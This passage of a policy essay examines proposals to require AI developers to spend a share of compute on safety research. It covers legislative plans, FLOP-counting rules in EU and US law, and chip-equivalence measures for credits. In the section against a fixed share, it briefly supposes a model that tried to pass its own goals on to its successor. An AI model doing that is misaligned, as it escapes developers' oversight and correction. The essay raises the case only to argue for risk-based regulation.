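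California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released a separate plan in November. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes an 85-page report on emergency shutdowns, audits and AI systems that develop their own successors. According to Wiblin, the plan would have companies report every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share AI systems use for AI research, and the state could cap that share. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) also mentions the cap. None of these accounts mentions a minimum share for safety.

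A cap on AI-led research wouldn't have the same effect as a safety minimum, because a company could use all the freed compute to serve customers. Unless California exempted safety work, the cap could also reduce it, since 12 per cent of the compute that Anthropic's AI systems used for research in one week in July went to safety. But an exemption would encourage companies to label other research as safety work. Wiblin warns that the law will already have to define AI research so that companies can't escape the cap by calling that research something else. The quarterly reports would at least give California figures for total compute, which it would need for any safety share.

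*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require companies to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and undergo independent review. It does not mention a safety share. The wider package that the bill came from would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, which might well include any safety share required by California.

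*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators were discussing a duty to take reasonable precautions. A company might cite its safety compute as evidence of meeting this duty, but Reuters couldn't establish what would count as reasonable. The president could also veto any of these measures. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but that it would be hard to get the 67 needed to override a veto.

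ARI has moved towards standards and inspection. Its newer plan for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have the government set minimum safety standards, check that developers meet them, and receive confidential quarterly figures on how far AI has automated developers' research. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, regardless of how much compute it had used to develop them.

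The voluntary agreements are no more specific about compute. Six AI and chip companies signed a nonbinding commitment at the White House on 29 September. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* dismisses it as little better than no regulation. The Associated Press reported that the commitment covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Press accounts mention no amount of safety compute. Earlier that month, three state legislators asked developers for an independently verified agreement to slow down "until safety research catches up", according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, an announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The announcement doesn't appear to say how much research that would take.

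It's unclear whether any large developer has publicly responded to Becker's bill or to the AI Futures Project's percentages.

### The case against a fixed share

A fixed share could waste a lot of compute. Safety research seems to use about 4 per cent of Anthropic's compute, according to a rough estimate from its published figures. A 25 per cent minimum would require about six times as much, or about twelve times as much if the company's total compute doubled over the following year. Its safety researchers might not have enough good experiments to run, and the easiest way to comply would be to run existing ones for longer or repeat them many times.

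Starting at 5 per cent avoids most of this, and AI systems that can run experiments themselves might soon use much more compute productively. The AI Futures Project also points out that some safety measures need a lot of compute while a model is in use, such as having one AI system monitor another. But if the monitored model is working for customers, the company can't publish the records without exposing its customers' data. The regulator would have to exempt monitoring from the publication rule or leave it out of the safety share.

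A regulator could also let companies save unused safety compute for a later year, when they might have better experiments to run. This would reduce waste, but companies with large savings could do very little new safety research for a while, much as refiners can use old renewable fuel credits in place of new ones.

The publication rule could also lead companies to drop useful private safety research. Under the 70 and 25 per cent minimums, any safety work that a company doesn't publish has to share the last 5 per cent of compute with training and capability research. The AI Futures Project considers banning safety research outside the published share, in connection with its proposed limit on AI-led research, so that regulators wouldn't have to decide which private work deserved an exemption. The auditor version would avoid this problem, but auditors would have to judge every project.

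The AI Futures Project itself thinks a well-run cap on risk would be better than a fixed share. With a constant share, most of the extra time comes while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would rather slow down later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more to help with safety research. A fixed share also doesn't address particular dangers. A company that discovered its model had been trying to pass its goals on to the next model could leave it in use and still comply, as long as the company spent 25 per cent of its compute on published safety research. Under a risk cap, the company would have a strong reason to withdraw the model.

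Fist, Khan and colleagues would also wait for evidence of danger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, they want the government to define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. If companies pass it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. Until then, they favour policies that cost little even if the danger never appears. A 5 per cent pilot might meet that test, but a permanent 25 per cent minimum almost certainly wouldn't.

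A fixed share has some advantages over these alternatives. In Gan's model, committing to a constant share has little downside unless safety work also advances capability. A risk cap could also lead companies to neglect research that takes years to produce results, because it rewards them for lowering risk now. And it depends on assessors' opinions, which companies would try to influence and a government could use to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project thinks a compute rule is harder to abuse in this way, because it applies the same percentage to every frontier company and makes violations easier to prove. That is a good argument for the customer minimum and for a safety minimum that only requires publication. It is a weaker argument for a safety minimum in which auditors judge each project's purpose, since a government could pressure the auditors too.

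## Counting operations: the FLOP in AI law

A rule that applies the same percentage to every company still needs a way to count compute. The EU, California and New York already measure the compute used to train AI models in FLOP, and they place extra duties on developers whose models pass a threshold. The European Commission has also explained how to count FLOP for models of different designs. These laws don't count the compute used for safety research, but a regulator who wanted a unit for it would probably start from their methods.

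### Thresholds in three laws

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

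California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law counts "integer or floating-point operations" and adds together those from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and any other material changes to the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has an identical threshold, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and also counts later training and fine-tuning.

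New York's law originally measured compute in dollars as well as operations. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the original version, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered smaller models trained on such a model's output, a technique called distillation. The legislature amended the law in March 2026, before it took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new definition of a frontier model follows California's, and that the heaviest duties now fall on companies with revenue above $500 million instead of companies that spend a certain amount on compute.

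The EU rules are the most detailed about what to include. The EU AI Act's introductory recitals say that the total covers activities meant to make a model more capable before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". (Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has written.) The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) go further:

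| Compute used for | Does it count towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Any training that changes the model's parameters, including reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a larger model from which this one is distilled | No |
| Training separate models that score this one's answers | No |
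| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Evaluations, red-teaming and research experiments make up much of the work a safety mandate would cover. A company could use a tenth of its compute on them and correctly report none of it under the EU rules. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating how capable a model is, but a regulator couldn't use the same list of what counts for safety credits.

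Some safety work counts toward the EU total. Training a model to be more honest changes its parameters, so the developer has to include that training. If a credit scheme also recognised it as safety compute, the same operations would bring the model closer to the AI Act's threshold and earn the developer credits it could sell.

### Two ways to count

The European Commission's page dates the guidelines to July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in 2026, which is probably a mistake but could refer to a revision. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms that they will guide enforcement.

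A developer may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. The Commission describes two. The hardware method multiplies chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and utilisation. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50 per cent utilisation, that is about 10²³ FLOP.

The architecture method needs no information about chips. For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, it is roughly:

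training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, with repeated text counted each time the model trains on it. In another of the Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how to reduce the error, which takes about 4 more. Two of these pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and two work out the parameter's own correction and add it to the corrections from other tokens. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that a parameter the developer has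 frozen needs only 4 operations, because it doesn't get a correction.

A finished model only makes predictions, so running it takes about 2 × P × D operations. Both formulas leave out the work of relating each token to the rest of the text, which the Commission treats as negligible for large models.

The two methods agree fairly well. In a comparison of 23 estimates reported by Erben and colleagues, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both figures and combine them with a geometric mean (the square root of their product). If the figures differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within about 18 per cent of each. A much larger gap would suggest that the developer had left something out or made a mistake.

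The Commission applies the permitted 30 per cent margin to the reported figure, which makes it wider than it sounds. A developer whose true total is 100 could report anything from 77 (77 plus 30 per cent is 100) to 143 (143 minus 30 per cent is 100). Two companies could therefore do identical work, stay within the margin and report figures that differ by a factor of nearly 1.9.

### A dense model and a mixture of experts

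The architecture method can be badly wrong for a model that doesn't use all its parameters on every token. A dense model uses all of them, but a mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. The parameters it uses for a given token are its active parameters.

Suppose one developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters, and another trains a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active. Both train on 15 trillion tokens.

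| Calculation | FLOP | Compared with the EU threshold of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Dense: 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10% below |
| Mixture of experts, active parameters: 6 × 50 billion × 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 55% below |
| Mixture of experts, all parameters by mistake: 6 × 1 trillion × 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | 9 times above |

The second model is ten times as large as the first but takes half as much compute to train. Estimating its training compute from its total parameters gives a figure 20 times too high.

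This mistake would be easy to make because the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, although it offers the formula only for some dense models. For other designs, it gives a more general formula that multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. This gives the right count for mixture-of-experts models, because experts that aren't used for a token add no operations.

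The hardware method would also expose the error. In the Commission's examples, an H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 2.5 million chip-hours and 9 × 10²⁵ takes about 50 million, a difference that would be hard to miss in a company's electricity bill.

### Near the threshold

The dense model is close enough to the EU threshold that the smaller counting rules matter. Training normally stores intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. A developer short of memory can discard these results and recalculate them when needed. Doing this for the whole model raises the count from 6 to about 8 operations per parameter per token, and the total from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵. The model stays below the threshold because the Commission excludes repeated calculations. But a hardware estimate normally includes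 every operation the chips performed, so the developer would have to subtract the repeated ones.

The rule on synthetic data could have a similar effect. Suppose 1 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic, and the developer selected them from 10 trillion it had generated. Generating those 10 trillion tokens with a 100-billion-parameter dense model would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, raising the total from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If the developer makes the data public, it no longer has to count that compute, and the total returns to 9 × 10²⁴.

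Generating training data can take far more compute than learning from it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move, more than 500 times the roughly 10¹¹ FLOP it used to train on that move. They would count both, because the moves were useful mainly for training that system.

### Low precision and better algorithms

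Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can do per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32 bits performs only slightly better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations.

Equal counting therefore suits a threshold meant to track capability. Under a credit scheme, a company that moved its safety experiments from 16 to 8 bits could earn up to twice as many credits per chip-hour. That would be fair if the experiments worked equally well in 8 bits, but a regulator would have to check this for each kind of experiment.

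Some newer designs barely fit the formula. BitNet, which stores each parameter in roughly one bit, replaces most multiplications with much simpler steps. Erben and colleagues estimate that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for a large BitNet model, which would reduce the dense model's total from 9 × 10²⁴ to 2.4 × 10²³. But they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by the energy saved, so it is closer to a measure of energy than a count of operations. A rule that counts all operations equally wouldn't allow such a large reduction.

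The EU and California may also differ on whether integer operations count. The AI Act refers to floating-point operations, whereas California's law includes integer operations, so a developer that trained a model partly with integer operations would have a clearer duty to count them in California.

Better algorithms are harder to allow for, because they change what each operation achieves. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary to reflect developments such as algorithmic improvements. Erben and colleagues say that the rate of improvement matters, but that measuring it by experiment is prohibitively expensive. They ask whether the authorities could pay for ablation studies, which remove one improvement at a time to measure its effect.

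Uncertainty about this rate would be a serious problem for credits that companies can save. Suppose a safety experiment takes 16 units of compute today. If better algorithms halve the compute it needs every year, it will take 4 units in two years. If they halve it every six months, it will take 1. A company that earned 16 credits by running the experiment today could then use them in two years to skip either 4 such experiments or 16. (Both rates are invented, and improvements in training might not reduce the compute needed for safety experiments by as much.) The regulator could make old credits lose value over time, but it would have to choose a rate.

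### Running a model instead of training it

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules based on compute thresholds and finds that none attaches any duty to inference. This omission matters for safety compute because testing a model or monitoring its work mostly means running models.

The same arithmetic applies, with 2 in place of 6. Suppose the two developers each run a million safety tests of 20,000 tokens, or 20 billion tokens per developer. The dense model needs 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and the mixture-of-experts model needs 2 × 10²¹. If credits were measured in FLOP, the dense model's developer would earn twice as much for the same tests because its model needs more computation per token.

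Monitoring could easily use more compute than testing. If another model with 50 billion active parameters read 10 trillion tokens of an AI system's work over a year, it would use 10²⁴ FLOP, or 250 times as much as the dense model's million tests. If a regulator counted monitoring toward the requirement, any company with many customers could far exceed it while doing very little research.

### Criticism of thresholds

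Compute thresholds have many critics, some of whom object that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU threshold is fixed, while the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold equal to the training compute of today's largest model would be a sixteenth of the largest model's training compute in two years.

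Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, because the present one would catch too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose a systemic risk. They prefer to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The Commission's priorities for the year included a review, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The amendments that took effect in July left the Article 51 threshold at 10²⁵.

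It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms now let smaller training runs produce equally capable models, which is a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include limited staff at the regulator and any progress society makes in protecting itself against models of a given capability.

A more basic objection is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. Some models now improve their answers by reasoning for longer when a customer asks a question, which uses inference compute that the thresholds don't count. A small amount of later training can also improve a model. Erben and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 405B, an open model, to prefer useful answers. This step raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 using about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training. California's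 legislators acknowledged a related limit in *California SB 53* (2025), warning that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future.

Regulators also have to rely heavily on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the regimes it examines has an independent technical way to confirm that reported totals are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Developers might avoid a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning, or splitting a run between places with different reporting rules.

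### The defence of a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points but argue that regulators have nothing better before a model exists. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take when planning it, but nobody can test the model until it is at least partly trained. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

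A high threshold also spares small companies the extra regulatory burden, because their training runs fall below it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes this as one of the threshold's main advantages. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a stronger case for FLOP as an objective trigger that lets regulators act early, though it too recommends considering other factors. *Beyond Training* concludes more modestly that thresholds are a useful first screen for new models but can't govern what happens after training.

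The EU rules use the threshold as a first filter that other evidence can correct. The Commission can classify a model as posing a systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't belong in that category. I find that defence convincing for a filter, but a credit market would use the count to settle accounts.

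### Why a currency needs a better count

An error in a compute estimate matters only if it puts the model on the wrong side of a threshold. A developer whose model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train could overstate the total by a factor of nine and still be below the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues use this point to justify ignoring minor activities that together make up less than 20 per cent of training compute. They argue that even doubling an estimate from 2 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ is a small change when thresholds differ by factors of ten.

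When a unit is traded, every error in counting it changes what someone pays and how much research someone else does. Suppose a developer does 100 units of safety research beyond its duty and credits sell for $1 million each. Under the Commission's 30 per cent error margin, it could report 143 units and receive an extra $43 million. The buyers would cut their research by 143 units, so the public would lose 43 units of research without anyone breaking the rules.

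Overcounting is also harder to detect than undercounting. To catch developers that understate their training compute, Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for the compute reported. Sellers of safety credits would instead be tempted to overstate their compute, and regulators have no comparable test for whether safety research is unusually poor for the compute reported.

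Changing a threshold is also simpler than changing a unit. The guidelines use a lower threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, and Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the Commission raised it from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP before publishing the final version. This changed which models the rules covered, but not the compute total of any model. A regulator that decided to count an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one would change the value of future credits and have to decide what to do with old ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency faced a similar choice when it corrected the credits for renewable diesel.

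One EU rule already compares compute at two companies. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model may take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the dense model, that is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original total, it uses a default threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. An approximate default works well enough for deciding who has to comply, but in a market, companies would learn which defaults were generous and use them whenever they had credits to sell.

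A regulator could reduce overcounting by requiring both estimates and giving credit only for the lower one. If the estimates differed by the average factor of 1.4, the seller would receive about 29 per cent fewer credits than under the higher estimate. Some honest sellers would receive too few credits, but they could apply for more with better records, as producers of renewable diesel can.

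## Counting chips: hours, ratings and H100-equivalents

A regulator could avoid many of these counting rules by measuring the hardware a developer sets aside for safety research instead of the operations the hardware performs. The regulator would still have to convert between kinds of chips, and the right conversion rate depends heavily on what the chips are doing. A GB300, one of Nvidia's recent chips, can count as anything from 1 to 100 H100s.

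### The chip-hour

Chip-hours are easy to log, because the software that assigns jobs to chips already has to track which chips each job occupies and for how long. But a developer could meet a requirement set in chip-hours by using its slowest chips. By the European Commission's figures, an A100 has only about 30 per cent of the peak speed of its successor, the H100.

The regulator would also have to define a chip. Nvidia builds its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, from two pieces of silicon in one package, so running one package for an hour could count as one chip-hour or two.

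### The rating in US export controls

US export controls already compare chips by a rating called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

If the rating left out bit length, it would typically double whenever a manufacturer quoted a chip's 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed. If a chip's rating differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

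The US Commerce Department applies the rating in entry 3A090 of its control list. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote that entry, setting the main limit at 4,800 and lower limits for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area. The department has since amended the entry, including in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

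For the H100, a data sheet from NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits, both with an asterisk. A rounded version of the sheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that such figures assume sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a model's numbers, and that the speeds are half as high without it. The export rating uses the lower speeds:

- 16-bit: 989 × 16 = 15,824
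- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The results agree because the H100 does twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. The difference of 8 comes from rounding. Anyone who missed the asterisk would get about 31,700, so two developers could report figures for the same chips that differ by a factor of two.

The agreement doesn't hold for every chip. Google's TPU v4, from 2021, has a peak of 275 trillion operations per second at both lengths. Among newer chips, SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, twice its 8-bit speed. The GB300 does about 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, three times its 8-bit speed.

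| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 4,400 | 2,200 | – |
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | – |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s at 8 bits, or 3.8 if its 4-bit result is included. A safety team whose experiments don't work in 4 bits gets no benefit from the extra 1.3 H100-equivalents.

Export regulations posted on CustomsMobile already require licence applicants to add up the TPP of every chip, and they refer to TPP allocations for individual countries. An order for 1,000 H100s has a total TPP of about 15.8 million. A mandate for safety research compute could use the same totals, multiplied by hours of use.

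The government has had to abandon a rating of this kind before. It replaced an older measure of computer performance in 2006 because the formula could not keep up with changes in computer design, and because it equated ordinary computers, built from cheap mass-market processors, with specialised vector machines that mattered far more for national security (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006).

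### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* uses a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, without sparsity, by the H100's. The GB300 comes to about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

The unit lets Epoch AI add up chips from different manufacturers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. The number of chips shipped rose about 65 per cent from the previous quarter, but the total in H100-equivalents doubled because the newer chips are faster. Across all manufacturers, the capacity sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

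Epoch AI also estimates how much capacity each developer uses. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the electrical capacity OpenAI had disclosed for its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts, using the specifications of Nvidia chips and a guess at which ones OpenAI had. Epoch AI puts Anthropic at 1 million or more, about half a million of them in Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a single site. It is less confident in its sales figures for Trainium than for any other chip.

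An outsider can estimate this much from a power figure, which is a good sign for auditing. An inspector with access to a developer's inventory could do much better.

Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long data centres take to install them. If developers could earn safety credits as soon as they bought chips, between a fifth and two fifths of that stock could have earned credits before it was switched on.

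### Memory, links and software

A chip reaches its peak speed only if data arrives from memory quickly enough. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends checking this with a roofline analysis, which compares the number of operations a job performs on each byte it reads with the number the chip could perform in the time it takes to read one byte.

The H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory and can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations, or about 295 for each byte. To write one token for one user, it has to read every active parameter, which takes two bytes, and do two operations with it. That is one operation per byte, so the chip runs at about a third of 1 per cent of its peak. If it serves 100 users at once, it can read each parameter once and use it 100 times, which raises the limit to about 34 per cent. (This ignores the memory traffic for each user's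 conversation.)

The mismatch between peak computing speed and memory bandwidth has tended to grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that speed doubled about every 2.3 years and bandwidth every 4.1. At those rates, peak speed rises 3.4-fold in the time bandwidth takes to double.

The amount of memory also matters, because it limits how many conversations a chip can hold. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory (141 gigabytes instead of 80) and faster access to it. Because their peak speeds match, the two chips count as equal under both the export rating and Epoch AI's unit. But if a model's parameters take up 60 gigabytes on each chip, the H100 has 20 gigabytes left for conversations and the H200 has 81, so the H200 can hold about four times as many.

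In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index to account for some of this. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) describes it as a way to compare chips for inference that takes into account memory and communication between chips. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work with long documents. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones.

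On this index, a GB300 is worth 8 H200s. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 is worth roughly 25 H100s. These figures imply that an H200 is worth about three H100s for this work, even though the two chips have the same peak speed.

Links between chips also affect their capacity. Nvidia sells nearly the same silicon in groups of 72 connected chips and in groups of 8, and Nexithon Technologies reports that a chip in the larger group has about 1.9 times the capacity of one in the smaller group on Epoch AI's index.

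The index is still calculated from hardware specifications. When Epoch AI checked it with Kimi K3, an open model, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. The index also leaves out software quality, which can change a chip's output on the same hardware. Standard Kernel, a software company, rewrote the code that runs models on Intel's four-year-old Gaudi2 chip. TecnoAndroid's *Intel Gaudi2 batte NVIDIA H100 nell'inferenza grazie al software* reports that the new code made the chip about three times as fast, and that it then generated tokens 60 per cent faster than one version of the H100. Standard Kernel ran the test itself, on a single workload that may have suited its code.

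### How much of the peak developers use

Large training runs reach a fairly high fraction of the chips' peak speed because they process many tokens together and can reuse each parameter they read. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent utilisation for the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s.

Inference can be far lower. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* lists results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in which eight B200s running the model DeepSeek R1 produced 58,582 tokens per second, or about 7,300 each. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so writing a token takes about 74 billion operations. Each chip was therefore doing about 540 trillion useful operations per second, which is 6 per cent of its 4-bit peak or 12 per cent of its 8-bit peak. (The true figures are somewhat higher, because this leaves out reading the prompts and relating each token to the others.)

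A regulator that assumed 40 per cent utilisation for every chip-hour would be about right for Meta's training run. If it applied the same rate to the 4-bit peak for the DeepSeek test, it would credit nearly seven times as many operations as the chips performed.

Even a measured utilisation figure can mislead, because a busy chip may be repeating earlier work. WEKA's *NAND Research introduces scorecard measuring graphics processor inference work* (2026) describes how an AI agent returns to the same long context at every step of a task. If the chip has deleted that context to make room for other users, it has to process it again. WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran an eight-chip server for eight hours with and without shared storage for these contexts. Nexithon Technologies reports that the storage raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold, and that without it, 60 per cent of context processing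 was repeated work. WEKA sells storage, so it has an interest in reporting a large gain, but chips do repeat work in this way.

### When the ranking changes

The MLPerf results let us compare Nvidia's B300 with the older B200 on different AI models. The GB300 and GB200 are versions of the same two chips designed to be used in larger groups.

| Model | B300 output ÷ B200 output | GB300 output ÷ GB200 output, per chip |
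|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.99 | 1.39 |

On DeepSeek R1, eight B300s beat eight B200s by 20 per cent. On Qwen3-VL, which processes images as well as text, the B200s are very slightly ahead. Different companies submitted the two Qwen3-VL results, using different software, which may explain the reversal, since the newer B300 is well ahead in the last column. If a regulator took its conversion factors from such a table, they would reflect the submitters' skill as well as the chips' performance.

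Other comparisons have the same problem. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceMAX* found that the ranking of AMD and Nvidia chips of the same generation depends on the model and on how fast each user wants an answer. OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip produces 1.5 to 1.9 times as much output per kilowatt as Nvidia's systems, but according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*, Nvidia's GB300 produces 20 to 25 per cent more per chip. OpenAI would therefore do better under a unit based on megawatts, like Bornstein and Bedi's, than under one based on chip-hours.

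For a GB300 and an H100, the choice of measure matters much more:

| Measure | H100s that one GB300 is worth |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 1 |
| H100-equivalents (peak 8-bit speed) | 2.5 |
| Highest TPP | 3.8 |
| Epoch AI's inference index | About 25 |
| Best case measured by SemiAnalysis, both at 8 bits | 65 |
| The same, with the GB300 at 4 bits | 100 |

The last two rows come from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2* and are upper limits, so regulators should not use them as averages. The inference index is probably the best guide for a safety team that tests how AI agents behave over long tasks. The ratio of peak speeds may be better for a team that trains small models to study deception.

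Suppose a developer must spend 2,500 H100-equivalent hours on safety research and plans to use them to test agents. It can use 1,000 hours on GB300s or 2,500 hours on H100s. If the inference index is right, the GB300s would do as much testing as 25,000 hours on H100s. The developer would probably keep the GB300s for its customers, who also value their inference performance, and use H100s to comply, so it would do a tenth as much testing as it would with the GB300s.

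### Capacity or use

An auditor can check capacity with an inventory, a data sheet and an electricity bill. Checking operations requires records of every job, including what precision it used and how much computation it repeated. Capacity is the better measure for a cap on hardware, such as Plan A's. A company pays for a chip's permit even if the chip sits idle, so it has a reason to use it.

A safety minimum reverses that incentive. Suppose two developers each reserve 1,000 H100s for safety research for 30 days. One runs them at 40 per cent of peak, while the other has too few experiments ready and averages 5 per cent. Both would earn the same credit for 720,000 chip-hours, although the first did eight times as much computation. Many developers would gladly assign the safety team hours that nobody else wanted, though few would deliberately leave good chips idle while customers were waiting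 for them.

Counting operations would solve the problem of idle chips, but it would also credit wasted computation. In the WEKA test, a developer without the shared storage would get credit for processing the same contexts repeatedly.

The best compromise is probably to count chip-hours only while a job is running, weight them by a published rating, and investigate jobs with unusually low utilisation. The regulator could use one set of weights for training and another for inference, since cloud providers can usually tell the two apart. It would have to revise the inference weights often. A table that was accurate for the Gaudi2 before Standard Kernel rewrote its software would have undervalued the chip by a factor of about three afterwards.

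## Whether equal compute buys equal safety

Even if a regulator could count every developer's safety compute exactly, two identical credits would represent different amounts of safety if one developer learned more from its compute than the other. Gan's model of how compute affects safety is the most detailed, but it covers a single developer and assumes the size of the dangers, so any conclusion about trading credits is an inference from it.

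### From compute to risk

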